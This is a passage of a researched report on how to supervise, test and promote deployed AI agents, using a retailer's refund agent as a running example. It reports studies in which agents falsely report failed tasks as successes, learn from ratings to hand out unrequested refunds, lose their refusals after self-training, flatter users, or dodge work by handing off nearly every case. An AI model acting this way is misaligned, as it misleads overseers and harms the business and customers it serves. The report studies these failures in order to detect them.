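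For some errors, no number of clean cases is enough. Taneja and Weber never promote agents for 13 of their 33 classes of action, including deleting code repositories and changing access rights, because a good record doesn't make those actions reversible. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* suggests requiring stress tests, no critical violations and staged limits on value before a promotion. Staged limits also make the statistics easier, because an agent that can't pay more than $50 can't make a $5,000 mistake in one payment.

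### Stopping early

Reviewing cases costs money, so the retailer wants to promote a good agent as soon as the evidence allows. But ordinary statistical tests require the number of cases to be fixed in advance. Suppose a manager plans to promote the agent after 59 clean refunds. If one fails, she extends the test to 93 refunds and allows one failure. If a second fails, she extends it to 124 and allows two. Each test is valid alone, but together they give an agent with a 5% failure rate a 9% chance of promotion.

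Sequential tests let her look after every case without this penalty. One method keeps a running score that starts at 1. To test whether the failure rate is below 5%, she can compare that rate with a hopeful guess of 1%:

- After each correct refund, she multiplies the score by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.
- After each failure, she multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
- She promotes the agent if the score reaches 20.

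If the agent's true failure rate is 5%, these changes cancel out on average, and the score provably has at most a 1 in 20 chance of reaching 20, however long she continues. If the rate is higher than 5%, the chance is lower still. If the guess of 1% is wrong, a good agent may take longer to pass, but a bad agent's chance of passing is still at most 1 in 20.

| Failures so far | Cases needed with a fixed plan | Cases needed with the running score |
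|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 73 |
| 1 | 93 | 113 |
| 2 | 124 | 153 |

She needs about a quarter more cases to be able to stop whenever the evidence is good enough. An agent with a true failure rate of 1% would pass after about 120 cases on average.

*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) uses scores of this kind, called e-values, for audits in which the tester chooses each case after seeing earlier results. Staff who notice that the agent struggles with gift cards could test more gift card cases without invalidating the audit. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) uses a method that ends testing once the estimate is precise enough. The method requires the cases to come in random order and the model to stay the same during the test. A retailer that gave its agent the easy refunds first would break the first condition and might stop testing before the agent reached the hard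 ones.

### Trainees, frozen agents and offline tests

A resident's early cases become less relevant to her current skill as she improves. If supervisors correct 12, 9, 7 and then 4 of her cases in successive groups of 100, her pooled rate is 8%, which averages four different levels of skill. Only the last group reflects her current skill, and 4 corrections in 100 cases are consistent with a true rate of up to 8.9%. Weber and Taneja's promotion rule uses separate windows, which suit a system that learns in this way.

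For a frozen agent, older cases are as informative as recent ones. If it fails 3, 1, 2 and 2 times in four successive groups of 100 similar cases, the retailer can pool the results into 8 failures in 400, for an upper bound of 3.6%. Using only the latest group would discard three-quarters of the evidence and raise the bound to 6.2%.

The retailer can also collect some of the evidence offline by running the agent on thousands of past refunds overnight, without paying anyone. A resident can't repeat last year's admissions. Reviewers still need to know the right answer for each case, but the retailer often has a record of the employee's decision and any later complaint.

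Repeated runs of the same cases are not a substitute for new cases. *New Report*, from the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes a model's accuracy on a fixed set of questions from its accuracy on the wider range of similar questions. Suppose the agent always fails on 1% of refunds and always succeeds on the rest. If the retailer runs 100 past refunds 30 times each, there is a 37% chance that the 100 include none the agent fails on. The retailer would then have 3,000 runs without a failure, but the agent's 1% failure rate would be ten times the upper limit on the failure rate that 3,000 different refunds without a failure would support.

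Offline results also carry over to live work only as far as the test resembles it. In a replay, for example, the customer can't answer the agent's questions or change their story. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* treats evidence from a sandbox, an isolated test environment, as specific to that environment unless the organisation has defined when it applies elsewhere. It also says that evidence of good analysis doesn't show that an agent can safely act alone. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues explicitly assume that tests from prepared starting points don't understate the risk in real use, and point out that the tests themselves can't check this.

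The retailer can check whether the replays are as hard as real work by comparing them with live cases under prior review. If the agent fails on 1% of 3,000 past refunds, it should fail on about 2 or 3 of 250 live ones. Ten failures would be a strong sign that the replays are easier than real work, and the retailer should then rely on the live cases alone. If the rates are similar, the retailer can use mainly the offline cases to measure the failure rate, and use the live ones to catch problems that don't appear in any replay.

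## What is supervision for if the agent does not learn from it?

If a retailer can test its refund agent on thousands of past cases overnight, it needs a reason to keep paying employees to check live ones. A surgeon corrects a resident's stitching today because she expects it to be better next month. But supervising the resident also serves other purposes, and some of them apply to agents too.

| What supervision does | For a resident | For a frozen agent |
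|---|---|---|
| Teaches | She works differently after a correction | Nothing changes |
| Catches errors | The surgeon stops a mistake before it harms the patient | An employee stops a wrong refund |
| Produces evidence | Ratings inform the decision to loosen supervision | Each checked refund adds to the operating record |
| Builds a relationship | She learns that she can call, and the surgeon learns what her calls mean | Employees get used to the agent |

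Patil and colleagues explain the first row by arguing that trust in a trainee grows because the trainee learns from supervision, whereas an AI system "does not learn from a supervisor's correction". They conclude that an organisation has to keep verifying an AI tool's behaviour over time.

The relationship mostly disappears as well. A resident is more willing to call a supportive supervisor, but a frozen agent's configuration determines how often it asks for help, however patient the employee is. The employee does become familiar with the agent. If she has learned which refunds it gets wrong, that familiarity is useful evidence about the agent. Otherwise it is only habit, which can lead her to approve refunds without reading them.

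### Supervising a frozen agent

An apprentice electrician's hours have value in themselves because he learns while he works, but a frozen agent is the same after 2,000 hours as it was at the start. The four weeks that the Cloud Security Alliance requires at the Junior level therefore matter only for the refunds that employees check in that time. At 2,000 refunds a month, the retailer could collect 59 clean cases, enough to rule out a 5% failure rate, in a day. A minimum period still makes sense if the work varies with the season, since four weeks in July include few Christmas returns, but the retailer should then say which cases it is waiting for.

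Stretch assignments also lose their educational purpose. A surgeon gives a resident an operation slightly beyond her ability, and stands beside her, so that the resident learns to do it. A frozen agent learns nothing from handling a difficult refund. The retailer may want to know how the agent would handle one, but it can usually test this on past or invented cases, without involving a live customer.

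Long supervision also does less harm with a frozen agent than with people. It may delay learning in young drivers and surgeons, but keeping a frozen agent under prior review for an extra year only wastes employees' time.

The most serious consequence is that the agent repeats an error until someone changes its configuration. Suppose it always pays refunds on gift-card purchases to the wrong account, and there are 30 of these a month. After six months, employees have made the same correction 180 times, and the agent will still get the next one wrong. A medical resident would probably have needed telling once or twice. The corrections protected customers, but they would have been more useful if someone had counted them after the first week and rewritten the agent's instructions.

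However, errors are easier to find when a frozen agent makes them every time. If employees check a random 5% of refunds, they have about a 79% chance of seeing at least one of the 30 gift-card errors in the first month and a 95% chance by the end of the second. They must still recognise the error when they see it.

A frozen agent's error rate can fall only by chance or because the cases got easier, so the Digital Apprentice's requirement that an agent improve before promotion makes no sense for it. But the rate can rise. *Agent Gym* (Omran, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) points out that an agent's behaviour is frozen at deployment while the business rules it must apply keep changing.

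### How a deployed agent can learn

Patil's statement is true of the model inside an agent, which stays the same until someone retrains it, but not of every agent. *Decision Context* (2026) describes the usual situation, in which an agent improves within a session because the model reads the user's corrections as part of the conversation. The next session starts without that conversation. Developers have three main ways to carry a correction over to later sessions.

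| Mechanism | What happens to the correction | How it affects later work |
|---|---|---|
| Stored memory | The system saves it, either as a record of the case or as a short lesson | When a similar case arrives, the system finds the saved item and adds it to the text the model reads |
| Edited instructions | A person or a program turns it into a standing rule | The model reads the rule on every relevant task |
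| Retraining | It becomes a training example | Training changes the model's internal parameters |

An agent's configuration includes its stored memory, instructions and model, so an agent that learns through changes to any of these is no longer frozen. Omran and colleagues at Google Cloud change the instructions. Their system wraps an existing agent, turns corrections into rules, tests the rules automatically and then sends them to a person for approval.

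*Decision Context* observes that most corrections never reach the agent's standing instructions. For medical agents, *The Path to Self-Evolving Clinical Systems* (Zhu, Tian and colleagues, 2026), a review of more than 300 studies, calls improvement through experience "an aspirational frontier rather than a solved capability". The best experiments come from simulated offices and customer-service desks.

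### Experiments in which feedback helped

*Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026) tested an agent on 97 banking requests from simulated customers. The agent could search about 700 policy documents, and a request counted as solved only if the bank's database ended up in exactly the right state. The agent attempted each request four times, in separate conversations. One version remembered nothing from earlier conversations. A second was told after each conversation whether it had succeeded, and wrote itself a lesson. A third was also given the correct sequence of actions whenever it failed.

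With Mistral Large, the agent without memory succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Learning from verdicts raised this to 10.3%, and learning from corrections raised it to 17.0%. With Claude Sonnet 5, a stronger model, learning from corrections raised success from 24.8% to 39.7%. The agents without memory did no better on the fourth attempt than on the first, as expected of frozen agents. The Sonnet agent that received corrections solved 26 requests on its first attempt and 48 on its fourth.

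This is good evidence that a correction can change later behaviour while the model stays the same, but weaker evidence of learning in the sense that matters for a resident. When the agent first received the later requests, its memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet its first attempts were hardly better than those of an agent with no memory. The lessons helped mainly when the same request came back. Tablan and colleagues reply that each conversation was different and that the lessons were general enough for another model to use. Both points are fair, but the experiment doesn't show that an agent corrected on one kind of request gets better at another.

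The agents also didn't retain everything. When the Mistral agent that received corrections solved a request, it solved the same request on the next attempt only 65% of the time. A manager therefore shouldn't assume that a problem is fixed because an agent handles a case properly after a correction. The feedback was also always accurate and immediate, unlike feedback from employees, and Tablan and colleagues work for the company that makes the memory system.

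*How Much Should an Agent Remember?* (Jayaram, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that lessons carry over to new work. The IBM team let agents practise on one set of tasks in simulated email, payment and shopping applications, turned the results into short written guidelines and tested the agents on 168 other tasks. Both sets of tasks used the same applications, so a lesson about how one of them lists its records could help with many tasks.

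| Model | Tasks completed without guidelines | With all its guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.3% | 95.2% |
| GLM-5 | 87.5% | 87.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.8% | 89.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 39.9% | 51.2% |

The gain ranged from nothing to 11.3 percentage points, so a retailer can't assume that adding a memory will improve its agent. The best amount of memory also depended on the model. DeepSeek's agent did best with all 191 of its guidelines, while the weaker gpt-oss agent did better with about 29 chosen for each task (55.4%) than with all 199. Condensing DeepSeek's guidelines to twelve rules removed most of the gain, because much of the value was in lessons that had come up only once.

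Random variation can also look like learning. When Jayaram and colleagues ran the same DeepSeek agent twice, about 32 of the 168 tasks changed between success and failure, although the total number of successes barely changed. They treat differences of fewer than about five tasks, including GPT-5.5's gain, as noise. An agent that succeeds after a supervisor corrects it may also have succeeded by chance.

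### Corrections that the agent has but doesn't follow

An agent that stores a correction may not follow it. In 2025, Anthropic had its model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in its San Francisco office and gave it tools for keeping notes. An employee questioned offering Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they were nearly all of the customers. The agent agreed and announced that it would eliminate discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

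The shop improved after people changed the configuration. Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second phase with newer models, revised instructions and better tools, including one that always showed what the shop had paid for each item. One of the most effective changes was making the agent check prices and delivery times before it answered a product request. Anthropic compares such procedures to "institutional memory". Nobody can tell how much each change contributed, because so much changed at once and employees had begun to tire of asking for discounts. But the people who ran the experiment did most of the learning, since they had watched the agent fail and knew what to fix.

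Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *TellOnce*, measured how often agents follow past corrections. They collected cases in which users had corrected coding agents, for example by telling them to delete temporary files before finishing. They then gave six models new tasks where the same preferences applied but the request did not mention them.

| What the agent had | Preferences followed |
|---|---|
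| No record of past corrections | 31.6% |
| A memory system that retrieved past corrections | 42.5% |
| All the corrections, written as rules | 55.0% |
| Only the relevant rules | 54.0% |
| The relevant rules plus automatic checks on the agent's work | 70.1% |

Agents given every rule still broke nearly half of them. Some repeated a rule in their plan and then failed to apply it. The biggest improvement over written rules came from a separate program that checked the work, so part of the 70.1% reflects better supervision rather than better learning. The test covered only 29 preferences across 19 tasks. In a larger test with simulated users, the full system cut the violation rate of GPT-5.6 Sol, a model released this year, from 100% to 39.2% on one set of tasks, while the quality of its work stayed about the same.

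For the retailer, a correction is therefore a proposal for how the agent should behave. The retailer can tell whether the agent now behaves that way only by checking its work on new cases.

### Memory that makes an agent worse

An agent can learn the wrong lesson, as a resident can, but its memory system can store that lesson and apply it thousands of times. One of the IBM guidelines was to keep requesting pages of records until a page came back with fewer items than the page limit. The agent assumed a limit of 20 when the application's default was 5, so it took the first page of five items for the last one and missed the rest. As a result, it failed a task that it had completed without memory. The guideline had strong support in the system's records because many separate runs had produced it, but this showed only that the conclusion was common. Jayaram and colleagues fixed the guideline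 by hand and write that they would not run a memory system unattended without some signal of whether its lessons are correct or out of date.

*Don't Just Trust Your Memory* (2026) proposes linking each lesson to the run it came from, so that the agent can check the lesson against what happened. On five benchmarks, this made memory help more and break fewer tasks. However, the link doesn't prove that the lesson is right.

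Deleting a bad lesson may not remove its effects. Suppose the refund agent concludes from a few small orders that it should refund late parcels in full. After it follows this rule for a month, its records show full refunds for expensive late parcels as well. If the system draws new lessons from those records, it may recreate the rule after someone deletes it. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, call this "error reproduction". *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) adds that erroneous records often get into memory even when people inspect the agent's work.

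Wang and colleagues tested three models on simulated household, shopping and science tasks to compare ways of using past experience. On average, agents without memory succeeded on about 41% of new tasks, agents that stored general rules on 49.0%, and agents that stored only the raw records of past attempts on 53.5%. The researchers' own method, which writes guidance for each task from the raw records and then discards the guidance, reached 59.9%. Storing rules usually helped, but the results varied widely. On the household tasks, one established method of storing lessons cut Llama-4-Scout's success rate from 29.3% to 7.2% but raised Gemma-4's from 72.7% to 96.7%.

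Experience can also discourage an agent from checking. Xu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Experience Rot*, had agents complete a task with a calendar, task list or mail service and then changed one detail of the service without announcing it. In one example, the calendar service renamed the "attendees" field to "guests". The experienced agent used the old name, although the current description of the tool showed the new one. The service accepted the request but stored an event with no participants, and the agent told the user the event was scheduled.

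When the service's documentation was incomplete, agents with no experience succeeded in 63% of tasks, those with still-valid experience in 100%, and those with outdated experience in 23%. With complete documentation, outdated experience still reduced success from at least 88% to between 26% and 49%, and the agents reported 347 of their 348 failures as successes. Experienced agents searched the documentation before acting in at most 6% of runs, whether or not their experience was valid.

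If the retailer's payment software switched from dollars to cents, an experienced agent might enter 40 and pay a customer 40 cents, then report a $40 refund. Xu and colleagues found that announcing the change barely helped. Making the agent check the result afterwards worked, but more than doubled the number of calls to the model.

The refund agent could also learn to please customers at the retailer's expense. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren et al., 2025) describes a service agent whose memory links refunds with good ratings, so it starts offering refunds that nobody asked for. The researchers wrote 40 such cases in sales, service, medicine and finance, each with a history in which a harmful shortcut had earned good feedback. Leading models of the time, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, took the shortcut in more than 60% of cases. The researchers wrote the histories to tempt the agent,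 so we can infer little from this figure about how often this happens in real work.

They also found that after a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder stored strategies from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%. A retailer that checked only whether its agent was getting better at the job would miss this kind of change.

### Retraining on feedback

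Retraining changes the model itself, so the effect doesn't depend on the system finding the right note at the right time. *Iterative Deployment Improves Planning Skills in LLMs* (2025) studies a simple version in which a model produces plans, a filter rejects those that don't work, and the next model trains on the rest. Successive generations became better planners. The process needs no explicit teaching because each model learns from the plans that were kept. This is also a danger, because when users filter by keeping what they like, the next model learns from an implicit reward that is hard to control.

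Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on tasks they generated for themselves. All of them became less safe on the researchers' tests, and the two models tracked over 200 training steps declined gradually. An agent that operates a computer lost its ability to refuse harmful instructions and stopped avoiding phishing websites. None of these models trained on corrections from a supervisor, who might have objected to the unsafe behavior. But the results show why Weber and Taneja's plan needs more than a quality check. They would reject a retrained model that scores worse on quality, and the tests behind that decision should cover what the agent should refuse as well as what it should do.

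### The length and purpose of a supervised period

| Agent | What supervision is for | When the supervised period can end |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Catching errors and collecting evidence | When there are enough checked cases of each type |
| With memory | Also supplying and checking lessons | When a test on new cases, with the memory frozen, gives a good enough result |
| Retrained | Also supplying training examples | When the new version passes on cases left out of its training |

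The retailer can plan a frozen agent's supervision period in advance, because the number of cases needed depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out. The period might last days for a common type of refund and months for a rare one. Employees should record each correction by type so that whoever maintains the configuration can see which errors recur.

An agent with memory needs separate periods for learning and measurement. While the memory is growing, each case tests a slightly different configuration, so early failures are weak evidence about the current one. The teams of Tablan, Wang and Zhou all froze the memory for at least some of their tests. The retailer could likewise correct the agent for a month, stop it from storing anything new, and then count failures on the next few hundred refunds. It is harder to say how long the learning should last. Tablan's Sonnet agent was still improving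 on its fourth attempt, so the retailer would have to watch for the point at which further corrections stop helping.

Promotion then removes most of the corrections that teach the agent. Suppose the agent gets 2% of its 2,000 monthly refunds wrong. Under prior review, attentive employees correct about 40 refunds a month. If they review only a 5% sample, they correct about two. If the agent goes on storing lessons, nearly all of them will come from cases that nobody checked or from customers' ratings, which reward generous refunds. The retailer could keep the memory frozen after promotion and add new lessons in batches, once a person has approved them and the agent has passed a test with them.

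If the retailer retrains the agent on a set of refunds, it can't reliably test the agent on the same ones. If employees check 2,000 refunds in a month, the retailer could set aside 400 at random and retrain the agent on the corrections from the other 1,600. If the retrained agent then gets 8 of the 400 wrong, the retailer can be 95% confident that the agent's failure rate on similar refunds is below 3.6%. Including the other 1,600 would make the sample larger, but the agent might get those right only because it had already seen the answers.

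## Does an agent's record still count after its model, prompt or tools change?

A surgeon who removed gallbladders safely on Friday can still do so on Monday, but an agent may lose a skill over the same weekend if its supplier replaces the model, an engineer edits the prompt, or another department changes the payment software. Each change creates a new configuration, while the operating record describes the old one. The new version may be better on average and still fail on refunds that the old one handled well.

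The retailer can't avoid this by refusing updates, because suppliers retire old models, and requests to a retired model fail. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises at least six months' notice for its generally available models and Anthropic at least 60 days. Kim searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, for changes that moved an application off a retired model, and estimated that 82% of them came after the shutdown date. Only 4.5% of the messages describing these changes mentioned a test suite. A business may be more careful than these figures suggest, since some of the applications were probably no longer in use.

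### Losses hidden by better averages

*What Aggregate Scores Miss* (Xu and Wu, 2026) cites a 2023 comparison of two ChatGPT versions as early large-scale evidence that behaviour shifts between releases. Xu and Wu ran the same 900 tasks 50 times each on GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. They counted a task as reliably worse if its success rate fell by at least 20 percentage points and chance could not explain the fall.

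| Test | Update | Average score | Tasks reliably better | Tasks reliably worse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Graduate-level knowledge | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 63.4% to 65.7% | 8.2% | 5.0% |
| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 45.7% to 53.0% | 17.0% | 6.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5 | 62.8% to 64.6% | 11.3% | 8.3% |
| Graduate-level knowledge | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 65.7% to 67.1% | 7.6% | 4.4% |
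| Olympiad mathematics | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 53.0% to 48.9% | 9.0% | 15.0% |
| Following detailed instructions | GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% to 60.7% | 6.7% | 13.3% |

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes fail, so an agent that is nearly always right would probably show fewer changes. The 3.9-point drop in the last row shrank to 0.04 when the scoring ignored small formatting faults. A customer wouldn't notice such faults, but payment software that requires an exact format might reject an amount because of them.

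The effect of a model update also depends on the prompt. *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab, 2026) studied AI systems that grade how relevant a passage is to a search query. With one fixed prompt, replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini cut exact agreement with human graders from 55.8% to 35.6% on one of two datasets. With a rubric-based prompt, the same update raised agreement from 39.0% to 45.1%. The paper reports that, across both datasets, the update lost 28.0% of the older model's correct judgements under the first prompt. The fall in agreement is too large for that, so the figure is presumably a share of all judgements. For a smaller update, from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash, the figure was 2.3%.

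Rewriting the prompts can recover some of the performance lost when the model changes. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes Tursio, a search product that turns questions into database queries. Its old prompts passed 100% of tests on GPT-4-32k, 98% on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5-preview. New prompts brought GPT-4.1 back to 100%. But the team keeps rewriting prompts until the tests pass, so a perfect score is weak evidence of how the product will handle new questions.

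Editing an agent's instructions can also make it perform worse. In April 2026 Anthropic told its coding agent to keep the text between its actions to 25 words or fewer and its final answers to 100. InfoQ (2026) reports that weeks of internal testing had shown no problem, but broader tests later found a 3% drop in quality, and Anthropic withdrew the instruction after four days. Most edits may well help. *MedSkill-E²* (2026) compares original and revised task instructions for medical agents built on three models. The revisions fixed 117 tasks and broke five, but one model got worse at screening clinical evidence, where the revisions fixed one task and broke three.

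For tools, the kind of change matters most. In *ToolRobustBench* (2026), agents succeeded on 97.9% of tasks under normal conditions, and on 86.9%, 72.4% and 49.1% under light, medium and heavy disturbance. They succeeded on 93.0% when tools were renamed, but on only 14.2% when a tool's reply left out evidence they needed. A refund agent could probably handle a renamed order lookup, but not one that no longer gave the delivery date. An agent with stored experience is more fragile, since renaming a field was enough to mislead the agents that Xu and colleagues tested. Xu and colleagues also point out that Todoist, a task-list service, treats priority 1 as the highest in some interfaces and priority 4 as the highest in others.

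### Four ways to treat the old record

The strictest option is to void the record. *Recursive Governance* (2026) requires an organisation to suspend an agent when the supplier releases a new model version, discard the baseline of its normal behaviour and revalidate the agent before it resumes work. It allows no waiver for the top two risk tiers. This is safe, but the agent does no work while suspended, and some records take too long to rebuild. The retailer needs 15 months of refunds to rule out rare, severe errors, but Kim cites trackers that estimate a model's life at 6 to 12 months, so the agent would lose its record before completing it. If the retailer also applied the rule to every edit, its engineers would have a reason to leave known faults unfixed.

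The easiest option is to keep the agent's level and rerun a fixed test, using past refunds with known answers from the old record. Casey, Roberts and colleagues (2026), in *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life*, used fixed tests at Verint, whose question-answering system handles 5.3 million chats a month and needs a new model about once a year. On the company's own questions, one candidate's accuracy was about 9 percentage points lower than the old model's, and the team rejected it. But the best automatic grader accepted an estimated 37.5% of wrong answers on those questions, so the team had to check a sample by hand and correct for the grader's mistakes.

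A fixed test also covers only the faults that somebody thought to test for. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing the update three days later. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the new version flattered users and fuelled their anger. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, the offline tests had missed the fault.

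A retailer that tests a new version of its agent only for wrong refunds could also approve one that completes few cases. Jiang, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, describe a food-delivery company's customer-service agent, whose tasks include refunds. They run each new version through the same 559 simulated cases and measure both how many it completes properly and how many contain a confirmed error. One experimental version had errors in only 1.88% of cases, fewer than the version they deployed, because it handed customers to a person straight away. It completed only 15.1% of cases.

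Better test scores also didn't always carry over to live work. Jiang and colleagues' second version beat their first on both measures in simulation. But with real customers, its satisfaction score was 8.0 points below that of the GPT-5.4 agent they wanted to replace, while the first version's was 4.6 points below. The two versions served in different weeks, so differences between their customers may explain part of the gap.

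The retailer could instead run the new version beside the old one on the same live refunds, with only the old one able to pay. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, call a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong a negative flip. With positive flips as the reverse, and both counted as shares of all cases:

new failure rate = old failure rate + negative flips − positive flips

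Suppose the two versions disagree on 60 of 2,000 refunds. Employees find that the old version was right on 25, the new one on 30 and neither on 5. If the old version's failure rate was 2%, the new one's is 2% + 1.25% − 1.5%, or 1.75%. Because the 2% comes from the old record, the employees only had to review 60 refunds instead of 2,000. They can also see which kinds of refunds the old version got right and the new one got wrong. If 20 of those 25 are for damaged goods, the new version shouldn't handle damaged goods alone, although it is better overall.

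Predicting the flips, for example from the model's confidence, would take even less work. However, Sheng and Lu, who tested only small models, found that the best predictor varied with the task and the update.

With this method, the retailer has to pay to run a second model, and the method works badly once the two versions ask the customer different questions, because the customer replies to only one version. Jiang and colleagues avoid that by splitting real customers between two agents, but the new version's mistakes then reach customers, and the results are noisy. Their latest version was 1.7 points ahead on satisfaction, a gap that could easily be chance, and 3.3 points behind on refunds and compensation, where there were few ratings. Satisfaction ratings can also be misleading. OpenAI released the flattering version of GPT-4o because it did well in trials with users, although some testers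 thought it seemed slightly "off".

The last option is to return the agent to prior review for a set number of cases. Ten Cate and Taylor recommend much the same for a resident who moves to a more demanding hospital. Of the four options, only this one lets the agent keep working while employees stop its errors, including kinds nobody thought to test. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes 299 refunds without an error. An agent that handles 2,000 refunds a month would reach that number in four to five days, but one that handles a dozen cases a month would need two years. A few hundred cases also provide little evidence about rare errors, and employees who trusted the old version may skim the new one's work.

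Whichever option the retailer picks, it should keep the old version available until the supplier retires it, as Jiang and colleagues do.

### Small, medium and large changes

Aviation regulators grade the differences between versions of an aircraft instead of applying one rule to every change. An agent's owner could do the same, but version numbers are a poor guide to how much an agent has changed. Xu and Wu found reliable changes in 13% to 23% of tasks, depending on the test, after the seemingly minor step from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5. The length of an edit is no better a guide, as Anthropic's word limit shows.

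The kind of change is a useful first filter. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) checks new versions of AI components for changes in their interface, permissions, behaviour and ability to recover from failure. Its checks blocked 18 of 24 faulty versions and none of the 18 sound ones. They caught changed interfaces and widened permissions most reliably, but missed six marginal faults, so the retailer also needs to measure what the new version does. It could rerun recent checked refunds and use whichever column of this table gives the larger grade:

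| Size | Examples for the refund agent | Decisions that differ from the last qualified version | What the retailer does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | A corrected typo; a reworded greeting | Fewer than 1% | Reruns the fixed test and keeps the level |
| Medium | A new release of the same model; a new policy rule; a tool that lays out its data differently | 1% to 5% | Runs both versions side by side, checks every disagreement and returns the affected types of refund to prior review |
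| Large | A different family of model; retraining; a tool that returns less information; any new power, such as paying by bank transfer | More than 5%, or any severe new error | Voids the record and starts again under prior review |

On this scale, the Gemini update would count as a medium change and the GPT Mini update as a large one, at least with the first prompt. The cut-offs are a matter of judgement, and a retailer should tighten them for refunds of $500. To claim that fewer than 1% of refund decisions differ, the retailer would need about 300 refunds with no differences.

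The retailer also needs to know how often the old version gives different answers when run twice on the same cases, as Jayaram and colleagues' agent did. If the old refund agent decides 2% of refunds differently on a second run, a 2% difference between the old and new versions is no evidence that the update changed the agent's decisions.

Comparing each version with the last qualified one, rather than the one just before it, stops small changes from adding up unnoticed. Ten edits that each alter 0.9% of decisions could together alter 9%. The same comparison would also limit the scope creep that Mello fears in Utah.

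A change can be graded only if somebody knows it has happened, and the 737 MAX showed the danger of relying on the supplier's description. The retailer can rerun its fixed test every night to catch unannounced changes. *AgentAssay* (2026) defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality. That definition is sensible for raising an alarm, but the absence of a significant drop is weak evidence that quality has held, because a nightly test of 50 refunds would rarely detect a fall from 98% to 95%.

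### Tuning an agent while its cases are being counted

Suppose the retailer requires 250 clean refunds for a promotion, and an engineer rewrites the agent's instructions after the 150th. Only the last 100 refunds come from the version being promoted. If all 250 are clean, those 100 rule out only failure rates above 3.0%, though the full record would appear to rule out rates above 1.2%. If the new version had instead failed on three of its 100, the upper bound on its failure rate would be 7.6% based on its own record, but 3.1% based on the pooled record.

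The mixture is most misleading when the tuning makes an agent ask for help less often, as Doctronic plans. Suppose the refund agent settled 80 of every 100 requests and passed on the 20 it found doubtful, and after tuning it settles 90. The old record has no decisions by the agent on requests like the extra ten, which are probably harder than the rest.

Overlapping changes also make it hard to find the cause of a problem. Anthropic made three changes to its coding agent in March and April 2026, including the word limit and a fault that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. Each affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a general, inconsistent decline. The company began investigating complaints in early March and withdrew the last of the changes on 20 April.

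Jiang and colleagues had a similar problem, because engineers kept repairing the software around the model while new versions were serving customers. They applied every repair to both agents at once, so they could still compare the two fairly, even though neither agent's scores were comparable from month to month. This would also work for a retailer that keeps an unchanged version running beside the one it is tuning.

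Otherwise the retailer should finish tuning before it starts counting, and label every refund with the configuration that handled it, much as Patil and colleagues recommend schools do for teaching tools. If a fix can't wait, for example because the agent has started paying refunds to the wrong accounts, the retailer should make it, grade it like any other change, and continue the full count only if the change is small. After a medium change, it could restart the count for the affected types of refund and keep the rest.

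## Which other assumptions about trainees fail for AI agents?

Even if the retailer never changes its agent, a manager can misread the agent's record by treating it as a trainee's. When a surgeon decides that a resident needs less supervision, she relies on the operations she has watched, but she also assumes that his skill on hard cases carries over to easy ones, that his mistakes are his alone, that he will notice when a case is beyond his ability, that he has something to lose by lying, and that he was trying to treat the patient rather than to score well. These assumptions are true of people often enough that entrustment scales can take them for granted.

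### Hard cases, easy cases and repeated cases

A resident who can remove a badly inflamed gallbladder can almost certainly remove an ordinary one, because the hard operation includes most of the steps of the easy one. An examiner can therefore test residents on hard cases and infer that they can handle easier ones.

An agent's skill is less orderly than a trainee's. A clerk who can work around a crashed payment system wouldn't stumble when a customer says "end my plan" instead of "cancel my subscription". *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 165 general-assistant tasks and 26 simulated customer-service tasks. Most of the agents coped well when the researchers made tools time out or return errors, but many did worse when the researchers only reworded the request.

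An agent's results also vary even when nothing changes, as the IBM team's repeated runs showed. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times and scored consistency as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. An agent that always succeeds or always fails on a task scores 1, while one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36. Consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, so a retailer can't assume that a more capable model will be more consistent.

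One run of a test can therefore mislead. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026), an agent built on Anthropic's Sonnet model attempted 87 tasks five times each. It passed 24 of them at least once but only 12 every time. A single run would have shown about 17 passes on average, without showing which of them the agent could repeat. On 50 of these tasks, the share with varying results ranged across models from 18% to 46%, with the Sonnet agent the highest. These figures are rough, because a separate set of runs of the Sonnet agent under the same configuration gave 25% on all 87 tasks.

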